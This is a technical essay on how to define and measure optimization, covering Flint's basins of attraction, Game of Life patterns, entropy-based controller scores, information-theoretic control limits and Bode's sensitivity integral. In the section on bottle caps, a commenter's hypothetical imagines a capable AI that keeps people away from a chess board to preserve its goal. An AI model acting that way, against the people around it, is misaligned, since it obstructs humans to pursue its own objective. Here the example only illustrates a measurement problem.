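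Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 after 100 steps. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step brings the estimate down to 2.916. Another 99 steps bring it to about 1.54, and it continues toward the same answer. The interruption changes every later estimate and perhaps the number of steps, but not the result. Flint points out that recovering from such a change is unusual for a computer program. Overwriting an important variable in a web server would probably crash it or produce a wrong response.

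Flint's code finds the right answer from almost anywhere between 0 and 15.8, but not from every number the computer can represent, which is how he describes the basin. Starting at −1 leads to the negative square root. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns 0. From 23, the first step overshoots to about −25.5 and the second to about 40.5, and the estimates keep growing until the program fails. These failures fit Flint's more general remark that every basin has a rim, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target.

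### Perturbations as other starting states

The program stores its current estimate but no record of how it got there. If the estimate is overwritten with 3 after 100 steps, the program therefore continues as if it had started at 3. A review of Flint's essay concludes from this that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant. A system must still reach the target after any perturbation that leaves it inside its basin.

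This is correct if the perturbations eventually stop. If they continue, the system may never reach its target, even if each perturbation leaves it in its basin. Suppose a draught cools the feedback thermostat's room by one degree at every step. At 15 degrees the thermostat adds exactly one degree, so the room stays at 15, although the thermostat would bring it close to 25 if the draught stopped at any point.

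A further problem is that nothing outside a closed system can perturb it. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night and removes some walls, the builders replace them the next day. But if the chamber is closed, the intruder must have been inside from the beginning, and under deterministic laws the starting state determined that he would remove the walls. A start with an intruder and a start without one are two different states, and saying that the builders cope with intruders means that B contains both.

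Some perturbations cannot come from inside the system. In the four-state system, no state has A as its successor, so the system cannot return from D to A on its own. We can include A in the basin, but only as a starting state.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions, one of which is robustness, or how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand and how large they can be. A ball in a valley will still reach the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore considers the ball and robot together more robust than the ball alone, and sees a continuous range from weak to strong optimization between the two systems.

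The robot also adds new ways to fail. Changing a single bit in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top. We can count both effects in a small model. The ball starts at one of five heights. There is either no barrier or one barrier in one of the four gaps between neighbouring heights, which gives 25 states. Gravity alone brings the ball to the bottom from 15 of them, or 60%, while a working robot succeeds from all 25.

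Suppose the robot's memory can have eight different contents. One makes it bring the ball down, one makes it carry the ball up, and the other six leave it inert. The system now has 200 states, and the ball ends at the bottom from 25 + 6 × 15 = 115 of them, or 57.5%. Adding the robot slightly reduces the share of successful starts. Flint's verdict holds if we care mostly about changes to the valley and the ball, but not if we count every change to the robot's memory equally.

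One commenter made the related objection that a tiny perturbation, such as flicking a switch, can turn off a strong optimizer. We may therefore need to know which part of the system does the optimizing before we can choose a useful scale for perturbations.

Duality is how well we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase has high duality. The system can recover if someone moves the vase, but small changes to the robot may stop it. A tree has low duality, since no one part makes the rest grow. A tree cut off at the base can sprout a new trunk. DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to a few copies hardly matters, so it isn't a separate controlling part either.

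Flint therefore doubts that one can always say whether a given part of a system is an optimizer. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimizes that person's income, since the income would stop without the liver. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

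A system is retargetable if a very small change to it can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different place, and a tree would need the same genetic change in every cell.

The feedback thermostat is easy to retarget. If its thermometer reads five degrees too low, it brings the room to 30 degrees instead of 25. Halving its heating and cooling power slows it but leaves the target at 25. In terms of sets, retargeting moves the system's state from one basin to another.

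### Measuring small sets and broad basins

We can say that the target T is smaller than the basin B without a measure if T is a proper subset of B, meaning that B contains every state in T and at least one more. But this condition is very weak, because a basin of a billion states and a target containing all but one of them would satisfy it. Saying that a basin is broad and a target small requires some way to measure sets.

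In a finite system, we can divide the number of states in B by the number in T and take the logarithm. For the four-state system, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. This equals the fall in entropy when all four states start with equal weight, because counting also treats states equally. But counting states doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about where the system started.

The count still depends on what we include in a state. One commenter on Flint's essay imagined adding dummy variables that the rule sets to zero at every step. If we add ten such on/off variables to the four-state system, the basin grows to 4,096 states while the target still has one. The result rises from 2 bits to 12, although the interesting part of the system hasn't changed. The commenter suggested using the simplest adequate description of the system, but expected the result to still depend on a prior.

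Counting states doesn't work for continuous systems, because a short interval contains as many points as a long one. We can measure length or volume instead, but these depend on the coordinates. Suppose a brake slows any cart moving at up to 10 metres per second to at most 1 metre per second. The target is a tenth of the basin when measured by speed, which gives 3.3 bits. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the target is a hundredth of the basin when measured by energy, which gives 6.6 bits.

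The choice of coordinates can change which of two targets is smaller. The range of speeds from 0 to 2 is twice as wide as the range from 9 to 10, but on the energy scale the first range covers 4 units and the second covers 19.

If we measure a target's size by its probability, we need to keep the starting distribution separate from the one that the rule produces later. Otherwise, a target that the system optimizes for would count as large, because we should expect the system to reach it. In the four-state system with equal starting weights, the target is small in the starting distribution and large in the later one. We still have to choose the starting distribution.

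### Exceptions and the word "tendency"

Unlike Flint's word "tendency", the statement about sets allows no exceptions, so a single ball that balances on a ridge would make it false for the whole valley. We could remove that state from the basin, but nobody could list all the starting states from which builders in a chamber would miss the target. Saying that almost all starting states lead to the target is more natural, but "almost all" again requires a measure.

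The square-root program shows how much the choice can matter. If it starts from a positive number below about 0.00000000125, the slope is already small enough for it to stop, so it returns the wrong answer. These starts occupy less than one ten-billionth of the length between 0 and 15.8, so measured by length, the program almost always succeeds on this interval.

However, computers do not space the numbers they represent evenly. The standard format has as many numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 4 and 8, as many again between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on towards zero. As a result, about 97% of the representable numbers between 0 and 15.8 are so close to zero that the program stops immediately. If each representable number counts equally, the program almost always fails. Flint's claim that the program tends to find the square root is reasonable, but it depends on weighting intervals by their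 length, or on some other weighting that does not favour tiny numbers.

### Bottle caps and other targets that stay the same

A bottle cap scored well in the previous section when the baseline was a bottle without one. Flint excludes it because its basin and its target are both the set of states in which the water is inside the bottle. If a water molecule is outside, nothing brings it back. A rock on a beach also fails because it stays in one piece but doesn't reassemble itself if it breaks.

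This is a good answer for the bottle cap, but it may exclude too much. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and who stops caring once anyone disturbs the pieces. The AI might work hard to keep people away from the board. But every starting state that leads to success already has the pieces in position, so the basin is no larger than the target. Comparing B with T therefore doesn't measure the AI's skill, which lies in how many threats it can prevent.

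### Black holes and simple attractors

Another commenter asked whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy creates a system that optimizes for a large black hole. Matter falls in from many different arrangements of stars, so a definition that includes the ball in the valley seems to include this case too. A robot differs from the black hole because it can overcome a wider range of obstacles. If a star has enough sideways speed to avoid falling in, the black hole does nothing to correct this.

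A black hole can count as a weak optimizing system without being an agent, since Flint intends his concept to be broader than goal-directed agency. The review of his essay argues that the concept is too broad to define the risks from AI, because pandemics and runaway global warming would also count as optimization. In the reviewer's view, the missing element is learning, since an agent must be able to steer many different universes without knowing in advance which one it is in.

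Simple attractors pose a harder problem for the cases Flint wants to exclude. He says that balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. But friction brings the balls to rest from almost any starting state, even if someone moves one along the way. The states in which every ball is at rest therefore form a target set, which is a tiny part of all the combinations of positions and velocities.

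Flint could reply that he means only the positions of the balls. The resting positions then cover the whole table, so the target is not small. But positions alone don't determine what happens next, so they are not states of a deterministic system. His verdict depends on describing the system in less detail when measuring the target than when predicting the motion.

A metal bar's temperature also evens out from almost any initial pattern, and uniform patterns are a tiny fraction of all temperature patterns. But if we count arrangements of atoms instead, nearly all of them have a nearly uniform temperature. Flint uses this second kind of count to argue that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, even though it moves toward maximum entropy. The same count would rule out the metal bar as an optimizing system. Under laws that preserve state-space volume, a set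 of complete states cannot shrink, so any shrinking must appear in a partial description of the state.

### Trajectories that target their own end

Someone can still choose the target after seeing what happened, but for a single trajectory this achieves very little, because a basin with one state and a target with one state are the same size. Convergence requires other starting states to lead to the same target. A perturbed satellite enters a different orbit and does not return to the old one. Flint argued in the comments on his essay that most systems behave like this, so they have no small target set to find.

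A commenter replied that we could define the target to include every direction in which the system might fly off. Flint's answer depends on calling such a target too large. Another reader suspected that in practice we judge whether a target is a natural category, and that this judgment depends on what we are used to seeing.

The restriction to sets is also a problem for goals without an end point. One commenter described an agent that tries to go faster whatever its speed, so no set of states counts as its destination. We can partly solve this with a sequence of targets: speeds above 10, speeds above 20, and so on. An agent that keeps accelerating eventually enters each of these sets and stays there. Yudkowsky's formula measures sets of this kind.

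The commenter proposed replacing the target set with a utility function. Flint objected that every system increases some function if we are free to choose it. He later accepted that an ordering might work, but only with a measure of how tightly it constrains the system. A constant function should give zero optimization, and one that merely follows entropy should give very little. He knew of no suitable measure, and noted that one based on the size or curvature of local maxima would not handle the agent that always wants to go faster.

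### Counting perturbations in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar applied Flint's ideas to John Conway's Game of Life, a deterministic world with very simple laws. It takes place on an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

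These rules don't separate an agent from its environment, so Krakovna and Kumar define an operation that combines the two. A pattern is the candidate agent, and a context is a board to place it on. A mask marks the cells that come from the pattern, and the rest come from the context. By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells and every cell that touches them. This operation makes it a well-defined question what the same agent would do in a different context.

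A pattern is robust for a target set within a set of contexts if it eventually reaches the target from all of those contexts. The basin is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Krakovna and Kumar require only that the board reach the target, but note that one could also require it to stay there. The two versions are equivalent if no state in the target leads out of it.

Their examples match several of Flint's. A block, a stable two-by-two square of live cells, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider, which moves diagonally across the board, corresponds to the satellite because a collision can redirect it and it won't return to its old path. An eater absorbs gliders arriving from a suitable direction and then returns to its original form, so Krakovna and Kumar compare it to the ball in the valley. A hypothetical mobile eater that looked for other patterns to consume would correspond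 to the valley with a robot.

They also treat perturbations as starting states. Instead of changing the board after 50 steps, they can include a glider in the context that will hit the pattern after 50 steps. In the comments, one of them said that some outside perturbations probably cannot be reproduced this way.

Retargeting works similarly. Rotating a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, can aim it at any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its output. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because a context can make the same changes. If a stray glider alters the computer's input, the computer will produce the wrong output.

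Each cell has only two states, so the smallest perturbation is to flip one cell. A block and the cells around it form a four-by-four square, so there are 16 such perturbations.

| Change | Number of ways | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a cell from the block | 4 | The block returns after one step |
| Add a cell that touches only a corner of the block | 4 | A different stable pattern with five live cells |
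| Add a cell next to a side of the block | 8 | The board is empty after four steps |

If the target is the original block, the system returns to it after 4 of the 16 changes. If the target is any stable pattern with live cells, the system reaches it after 8 of the changes, and if the empty board also counts, after all 16.

This percentage also depends on how much of the board we include. A lone live cell more than two cells away from the block dies at the next step without affecting it. In a hundred-by-hundred area with the block in the middle, at most 32 of the 10,000 possible changes can do lasting damage. The block therefore recovers from at least 99.7% of the possible changes, compared with 25% in the small square.

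Krakovna and Kumar ran into a version of this problem. They had originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again if someone adds a few cells that cannot survive. They withdrew the example after realizing that every finite pattern is robust in this way, since there is always empty space around it. One commenter accepted this result, and compared it to two distant planets that will collide whatever people on Earth do. On this view, the board can contain several independent optimizing systems, and we should analyse them separately.

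Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure size. They considered counting the boards in a set, counting live cells, measuring the smallest rectangle around the live cells, and using the length of the shortest description. A commenter suggested giving every board equal weight, so that the size of a set would be the logarithm of the number of boards in it. On a ten-by-ten grid with 2¹⁰⁰ possible boards, a target with one board would be 100 bits smaller than the set of all boards. Conway's infinite grid has infinitely many possible boards, so counting them does not give a finite ratio.

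## Entropy removed by a controller's correlation with its surroundings

Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. Bostock's first attempt instead divides the universe into two parts and asks how much it matters that the state of one part matches the state of the other. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the universe into parts A and B. At each step, the state of A determines how B changes, and the state of B determines how A changes.
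2. Choose a joint distribution P, which gives a probability to every pair of states. Run the rule for one step and calculate the entropy of the result.
3. Go back to the start and remove the correlation. The new distribution is P′(a, b) = P(a) × P(b), so each state of A and each state of B is as likely as before, but knowing one no longer helps to predict the other. Run the same rule for one step and calculate the entropy again.
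4. Subtract the first entropy from the second. The difference is the optimizing strength of P.

The second run takes the place of a null action. The method doesn't require removing A or switching it off, because A still acts with the same mixture of states. Bostock compares this to an agent that picks a random move from its usual selection. The method also works with a single step, so it doesn't rely on repeated action.

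### Two thermostats with three settings

Bostock's example is a room that can be hot, warm or cold, with a thermostat set to high, low or off. High warms the room by one level, low keeps its temperature the same, and off lets it cool by one level. The first thermostat switches to off if the room is hot, to low if it is warm and to high if it is cold. A smarter version anticipates the next temperature and behaves differently from the first in two of the nine states.

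| Room and setting now | Next, first thermostat | Next, smarter thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| hot, high | hot, off | hot, off |
| hot, low | hot, off | hot, off |
| hot, off | warm, off | warm, low |
| warm, high | hot, low | hot, low |
| warm, low | warm, low | warm, low |
| warm, off | cold, low | cold, low |
| cold, high | warm, high | warm, low |
| cold, low | cold, high | cold, high |
| cold, off | cold, high | cold, high |

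Bostock starts with a helpful correlation. The states (hot, off), (warm, low) and (cold, high) each have a probability of 1/3, so the setting always suits the temperature. With the first thermostat, the room is always warm after one step, but the setting can still be high, low or off. These three states are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Removing the correlation gives each of the nine states a probability of 1/9. After one step, (hot, off) and (cold, high) each have probability 2/9 and five other states each have 1/9, so the entropy is about 2.7 bits. The optimizing strength is therefore about 1.1 bits.

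The smarter thermostat sends all three correlated states to (warm, low), which leaves zero entropy. From the uncorrelated start, it ends with probability 1/3 on (warm, low), 2/9 each on (hot, off) and (cold, high), and 1/9 each on (hot, low) and (cold, low). This distribution has an entropy of about 2.2 bits. Since the correlated start leads to zero entropy, the thermostat's optimizing strength is also about 2.2 bits.

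### Subtracting the correlation at the start

The two starting distributions already differ in entropy before anything happens. The correlated one has 1.58 bits and the uncorrelated one has 3.17. The difference between them is the mutual information of the room and the thermostat, which is the average number of bits that learning the state of one saves in specifying the state of the other:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

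The initial difference here is 1.58 bits, because knowing the setting is enough to know the temperature. In a second post, Bostock subtracts this difference from the optimizing strength. The table applies the correction to the original example, with all differences calculated before rounding.

| Entropy in bits | First thermostat | Smarter thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated start | 1.58 | 1.58 |
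| Correlated, one step later | 1.58 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated start | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Uncorrelated, one step later | 2.73 | 2.20 |
| Optimizing strength | 1.14 | 2.20 |
| Corrected score | −0.44 | 0.61 |

The corrected score equals the entropy the rule removes from the correlated start minus the entropy it removes from the uncorrelated one. The first thermostat removes no entropy from the correlated start, because it sends three states to three distinct states. It removes 0.44 bits from the uncorrelated start, where some states merge, so its score is −0.44 bits.

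The uncorrected strength mostly reflects a correlation that Bostock built into the starting conditions. Suppose a room and a thermostat start with the same correlation and never change. Their entropies stay at 1.58 and 3.17 bits, so their optimizing strength is 1.58, which is higher than the first thermostat's. The correction reduces this to zero, which is the right value for a system that never changes.

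However, the correction doesn't distinguish helpful matches from harmful ones. If we pair a hot room with high, a warm room with low and a cold room with off, the first thermostat leaves each room at its original temperature. Its strength is still 1.14 bits and its corrected score is still −0.44, the same as with the helpful pairing. Both numbers measure how concentrated the joint distribution is, and neither uses an ordering that ranks warm rooms above hot ones.

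### Correlation that the rule creates

Bostock's second post also addresses the choice of correlation. It starts one step earlier, with a distribution in which the two parts are independent, and lets the rule determine the correlation.

If all nine states are equally likely at the earlier step, the first thermostat creates 0.44 bits of mutual information. One step later, the entropy is 2.73 bits with or without this correlation, so the optimizing strength is zero and the corrected score is again −0.44. Bostock explains the zero by following the trajectories. A room that starts at (warm, low) stays there. From any other state, it enters a cycle of six states, going from hot to warm to cold and back because the thermostat always reacts too late.

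The smarter thermostat creates 0.82 bits of mutual information. The next step leaves 0.99 bits of entropy with the correlation and 2.09 without it, which gives a strength of 1.11 and a corrected score of 0.28. All nine starting states reach (warm, low) within three steps. In this example, the sign of the corrected score agrees with Flint's definition. The smarter thermostat has a basin of nine states and a target of one, while the first thermostat has no larger basin around (warm, low).

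The equal weights at the earlier step are still an imposed prior. Bostock thought a maximum-entropy distribution was natural in some sense, and hoped to define an equally natural distribution around any given state, then narrow it until no uncertainty was left.

### Narrowing the distribution to a point

At the end point of this process, the score is always zero. If P is a point mass on (hot, off), the room is certainly hot and the setting is certainly off. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same point mass, so there is no correlation to remove, and P′ and P remain identical at every later step. The thermostat may respond perfectly to the temperature, but the method can't detect this when only one temperature is possible.

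Bostock therefore tested how the score behaves as it approaches zero, using a distribution controlled by a parameter ε that ranged from 0.1 down to 10⁻¹⁰. As the distribution narrowed, the corrected score approached half of the distribution's entropy. Bostock found this odd and offered no explanation.

We can get the same fraction by hand for the smarter thermostat. Suppose the room is almost certainly warm but has a probability ε of being hot and ε of being cold, and that the setting is almost certainly low but has a probability ε of being high and ε of being off. For very small ε, the entropy is roughly proportional to the total probability of all states other than (warm, low):

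- At the start, this probability is 4ε.
- One step later, it is still 4ε, or 6ε if we remove the correlation.
- After another step, it is 2ε with the correlation and 6ε without it.

The corrected score is then proportional to (6 − 2) − (6 − 4) = 2, which is half of the original 4.

But the fraction depends on the shape of the distribution. The score equals the whole entropy if only the temperature is uncertain, and zero if only the setting is. So even the limit depends on how much of the prior uncertainty was about the room. Someone who knows the exact state has no reason to approach it in one way rather than another.

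The method failed completely on a continuous thermostat, where the temperature and the thermostat's activity are both real numbers. Bostock found the entropies hard to estimate. They also depend on the choice of coordinates and can be negative. Replacing entropy with the logarithm of the variance didn't help, because the corrected score was then always zero and the uncorrected one fluctuated widely.

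The correction is zero because Bostock's rule is linear. The rule turns a small square of states into a rhombus and multiplies every area by the same factor, so it changes the entropy by the same amount whether or not the two parts are correlated. The correction subtracts one of these changes from the other, so better estimates of the entropies would also have given zero. Bostock later abandoned entropy for a measure based on derivatives.

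### How much a controller can gain from information

Control theory has a more general result about correlation and entropy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a controller by three variables: the system's initial state X, the controller's state C, and the system's state X′ after the controller has acted. A blind controller chooses its action independently of X. A sighted controller's action depends on X, so that X and C have positive mutual information. The theorem limits how much entropy a sighted controller can remove from the system:

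H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C).

ΔH_blind is the maximum entropy reduction over all blind controllers and all initial distributions. Each bit of information allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond this maximum.

The proof looks at one action at a time. Among the cases in which a sighted controller takes a particular action c, the system has some distribution of initial states. For those cases, the controller does exactly what a blind controller that always takes c would do, so it can't remove more than ΔH_blind. The same limit holds when we average over all the actions:

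H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Here H(X | C) is the average entropy of X once we know C. Knowing C can't increase the entropy of X′ on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C). Therefore H(X′) is at least H(X | C) − ΔH_blind. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave the bit alone or flip it. A blind controller can't remove any entropy, because both actions only rearrange the two states. A controller that reads the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the result is always 0. This controller has one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

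If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But a controller can also have information without removing any entropy. If the bit is already 0 with probability 0.9, the same controller has 0.21 bits of information, but the bit is still 0 with probability 0.9 afterwards, so its entropy doesn't change.

A sensor that is always wrong also provides a full bit of information. The controller then always produces 1, and the entropy still falls by one bit. Like Bostock's score, the theorem does not rank outcomes, so a controller that reliably brings about the wrong result counts as fully effective. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, which can rank some outcomes as better than others.

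### Why the blind controller may choose its starting point

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows that the theorem would be false if it compared a controller with blind controllers that face the same initial distribution. In one of its examples, the state and the action are both strings of five bits. If the action matches the state, the next state is 00000. Otherwise, the next state is one of the other 31 strings, chosen at random.

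Suppose only two initial strings are possible, each with probability 1/2. A controller that knows which one occurred has one bit of information and always matches the string, so it removes one bit of entropy. A blind controller can do no better than guess one of the two. It is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits, a reduction of about −2.5 bits. With this baseline, the theorem would limit the informed controller to a reduction of about −2.5 + 1 = −1.5 bits, which is false because that controller removes 1 bit, about 3.5 bits more than the blind one.

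In the actual theorem, the blind controller can also start from a single known string. The controller can then match that string every time, which keeps the entropy at zero. ΔH_blind is therefore 0, and the theorem correctly gives 1 ≤ 0 + 1.

This generous baseline can hide how much information a controller has. If the system's rule sends every state to the same place, a blind controller can remove all the entropy, so a large reduction is not evidence that a controller has any information. In a less extreme example from *Proof Explained*, an action that matches the five-bit string changes it to 00000, and any other action leaves it unchanged. A blind controller can remove at most one bit of entropy. If all strings are equally likely, a controller that observes the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last removes 2.17 bits. The theorem implies that this controller has at least 1.17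 bits of information, although it has 4. If every initial string ends in 1, the same controller removes all 4 bits of entropy, and we can infer that it has at least 3 bits of information.

### The same rooms, measured by the theorem

The theorem gives the same result for both three-setting thermostats in Bostock's example of helpful correlation. The room's entropy falls from 1.58 bits to zero, and the thermostat has 1.58 bits of information about the room. The two versions differ only in how they change their own setting. The theorem leaves out this change, but Bostock's joint entropy includes it, and the first thermostat's setting still records how warm the room was.

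A blind thermostat set to high merges hot and warm rooms, so it can remove up to 1 bit of entropy. The theorem therefore implies only that the thermostats have at least 0.58 bits of information. Bostock's own baseline, the distribution that the same settings would produce without the correlation, gives a tighter bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the room's final distribution from this baseline cannot exceed the mutual information. With the correlation, the room is certainly warm, and without it, the room is equally likely to be hot, warm or cold. The divergence is therefore log₂ 3, which accounts for all 1.58 bits.

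The theorem also distinguishes the feedback thermostat from the playback device when we start with a range of temperatures. A fixed sequence of heating and cooling, like the playback device's, can only shift the range. The feedback thermostat narrows it by 1.52 bits over ten steps, so its actions must contain at least 1.52 bits of information about the initial temperature.

In practice its reading is much more precise than that. Touchette and Lloyd get an exact match between information and entropy removed with a cruder sensor. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any temperature from 5 to 45 degrees, and a sensor detects only which of eight 5-degree bands it is in, which gives 3 bits of information. A heater that moves the middle of the band to 25 degrees leaves the room somewhere between 22.5 and 27.5 degrees, an eighth of the original range, and so removes 3 bits of entropy.

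### Whose distribution it is

The person who analyses the system assigns the probabilities in the theorem. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd assign a random variable to the system they want to control. Their reasons include an unknown environment, noisy inputs and processes that the model leaves out. Another reason is that some deterministic systems are so sensitive to small differences that they behave as if they were random.

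Their example of such a system is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). For many values of r the map is chaotic, so nearby numbers move apart quickly. If every available action doubles the width of a small interval of possible states, a blind controller loses one bit at each step. To keep the state within a fixed interval, a controller must gain at least one bit per step. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) describes a similar balance for controllers that run continuously. The system's own motion can only reduce the mutual information, and in a steady state the controller must replace it as fast as it is lost.

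The one-bit sensor's 10% error rate also requires a prior. Touchette and Lloyd point out that we can represent any noisy process as a deterministic one with an additional, unobserved variable. In a deterministic universe, the complete state fixes whether the sensor will be right this time, and the 10% reflects the probability distribution someone has assigned to that hidden variable.

These probabilities need not be the controller's own credences. The mutual information depends only on how the controller's state varies with the system's state across the cases the prior includes, so a bimetal strip can have high mutual information with the system even though it has no beliefs. The engineer who knows her room's exact starting temperature must assign zero mutual information to her controller, even if it stores a detailed table of temperatures.

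## Comparing a system that responds with one whose actions are frozen

Bostock's entropy method always gives zero when someone knows the exact starting state. Later in 2022, a third post replaced the distribution with a small change to a single variable. Bostock claimed that this removes uncertainty and absolute time from the definition.

The method treats the universe as a causal network. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. In a heated room, the temperature at each step is a node, and so is the device's action at each step. The arrows put the nodes in order, so "earlier" and "later" don't require a shared clock. We choose a part A of the network, such as all the device's actions, and two variables outside A: an earlier one, p, and a later one, f. The measurement then has three steps:

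1. Change p slightly and let everything that depends on it respond, including A. Record how much f changes.
2. Make the same change to p, but hold every variable in A at the value it actually had. This is the frozen world. Record how much f changes there.
3. Divide the change in f with A responding by the change in f with A frozen. Find the limit of this ratio as the change in p shrinks to zero, and take minus its logarithm.

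The result is the response score:

Op(A; p, f) = −ln[(df/dp with A responding) / (df/dp with A frozen)].

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The score is positive if A's response makes the effect on f smaller, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the effect larger.

### Scores for the two thermostats

Let A be the actions of the feedback thermostat, p the starting temperature and f the temperature n steps later. If the room starts δ degrees warmer, the thermostat removes a fraction k of the extra warmth at each step, so δ(1 − k)ⁿ is left. In the frozen world it repeats its original actions, and all of δ remains. Therefore

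Op = −ln(1 − k)ⁿ = −n ln(1 − k).

With k = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 1.05 nats, or 1.52 bits. The playback device acts the same way at every temperature, so freezing its actions changes nothing. The ratio is 1 and the score is zero. The frozen world of the feedback thermostat is the same as the playback room.

Flint's basins also distinguished the two devices, but that required checking many starting temperatures, whereas the response score uses only those very close to the actual one.

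Bostock's example started at 35 degrees with a target of 25, k = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, and changed the starting temperature by 0.001 degrees. Its thermostat reads the temperature one step late, which makes little difference. The formula above gives a final score of about 10 nats. Bostock found that doubling k roughly doubled the score, and that adding even a very large regular swing in temperature left it unchanged. The rule is linear, so the swing adds the same amount to the actual, responding and frozen temperatures and cancels when we subtract one from another.

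The score also separates a device's contribution from convergence that would happen anyway. Suppose the room loses 5% of its difference from the outside temperature at each step. Even with a playback device, rooms that start at different temperatures become more alike, so a broad basin leads to a small target. The playback device still scores zero, because freezing its actions doesn't change the leak. With the feedback thermostat, 85% of a change in the room's temperature remains after each step if the device responds, and 95% if we freeze it. After ten steps the score is 10 × ln(0.95/0.85) = 1.11 nats, which measures only the convergence that the thermostat adds to the leak's.

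### Why no prior or choice of units is needed

The calculation uses the rule and the actual history. It doesn't weight the changed starting temperature by its probability or require anyone to be uncertain. An engineer who knows that her room started at exactly 15 degrees gets the same 1.05 nats as a visitor who later works through the records, so Baker's objection from full knowledge doesn't apply. The frozen world may still not be a legitimate counterfactual, because in that world the device breaks the rule that normally governs it.

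The choice of units cancels out too. If we measure f on a new scale g(f), both effects are multiplied by the slope g′ at the actual value of f. If we measure p on a new scale, both effects are divided by the slope of that scale.

For example, suppose a cart ends up at 5 metres per second, and a speed controller reduces the final effect of a small disturbance from 0.1 to 0.02 metres per second. If the cart weighs two kilograms, its kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed, so near 5 metres per second each effect is about ten times larger in joules. The ratio of the reduced effect to the original is one fifth on either scale, and the score is 1.61 nats. By contrast, the size of the brake's basin relative to its target depended on the scale.

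This only works if the new scale has a nonzero slope at the actual value. If the cart ends at rest, a small change in speed has no first-order effect on its energy, so the ratio in joules is zero divided by zero.

### The sensitivity function and Bode's integral

Control engineers use a ratio of the same kind, which they call the sensitivity function. It compares the effect of a disturbance with the feedback connected to its effect without feedback, separately for each frequency. If L is the loop gain, which describes how a signal changes on one trip around the feedback loop, then

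S = 1/(1 + L).

For the feedback thermostat, L = k/(z − 1), where z = e^(iω) and ω is the disturbance's frequency in radians per step. This gives |S| = |z − 1| / |z − 1 + k|. The response score applies to a single change, and −log |S| is its counterpart for a disturbance that keeps repeating.

Suppose a draught alternately warms and cools the room by up to 0.1 degrees per step. The table shows how far the temperature swings to either side of its average path, with k = 0.1.

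| Length of the draught's cycle | Swing with the playback device (degrees) | Swing with the feedback thermostat (degrees) | −ln of the ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 15.9 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| 100 steps | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 20 steps | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.00 |
| 10 steps | 0.162 | 0.168 | −0.04 |
| 2 steps | 0.050 | 0.053 | −0.05 |

The thermostat almost eliminates slow swings but makes fast ones slightly worse. If the draught reverses at every step, each correction takes effect when the draught is already pushing the temperature in the same direction.

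Bode's integral, which Hendrik Bode discovered, shows that such a trade-off is often unavoidable. If a system is stable without feedback and its loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

Suppression at some frequencies must therefore be balanced by amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise elsewhere. A corresponding rule applies to systems that change in steps, such as the thermostat. The thermostat strongly suppresses disturbances with cycles longer than about 20 steps and slightly amplifies those in the remaining 90% of the frequency range, and the average of ln|S| over the whole range is exactly zero.

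Amplification and suppression do not always balance. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) shows that for systems that change in steps, the total depends on how unstable the system is without feedback. If uncorrected deviations double at each step, the average of log₂|S| is 1 bit, so amplification must outweigh suppression. This matches the one bit of information per step that a controller needs in such a system.

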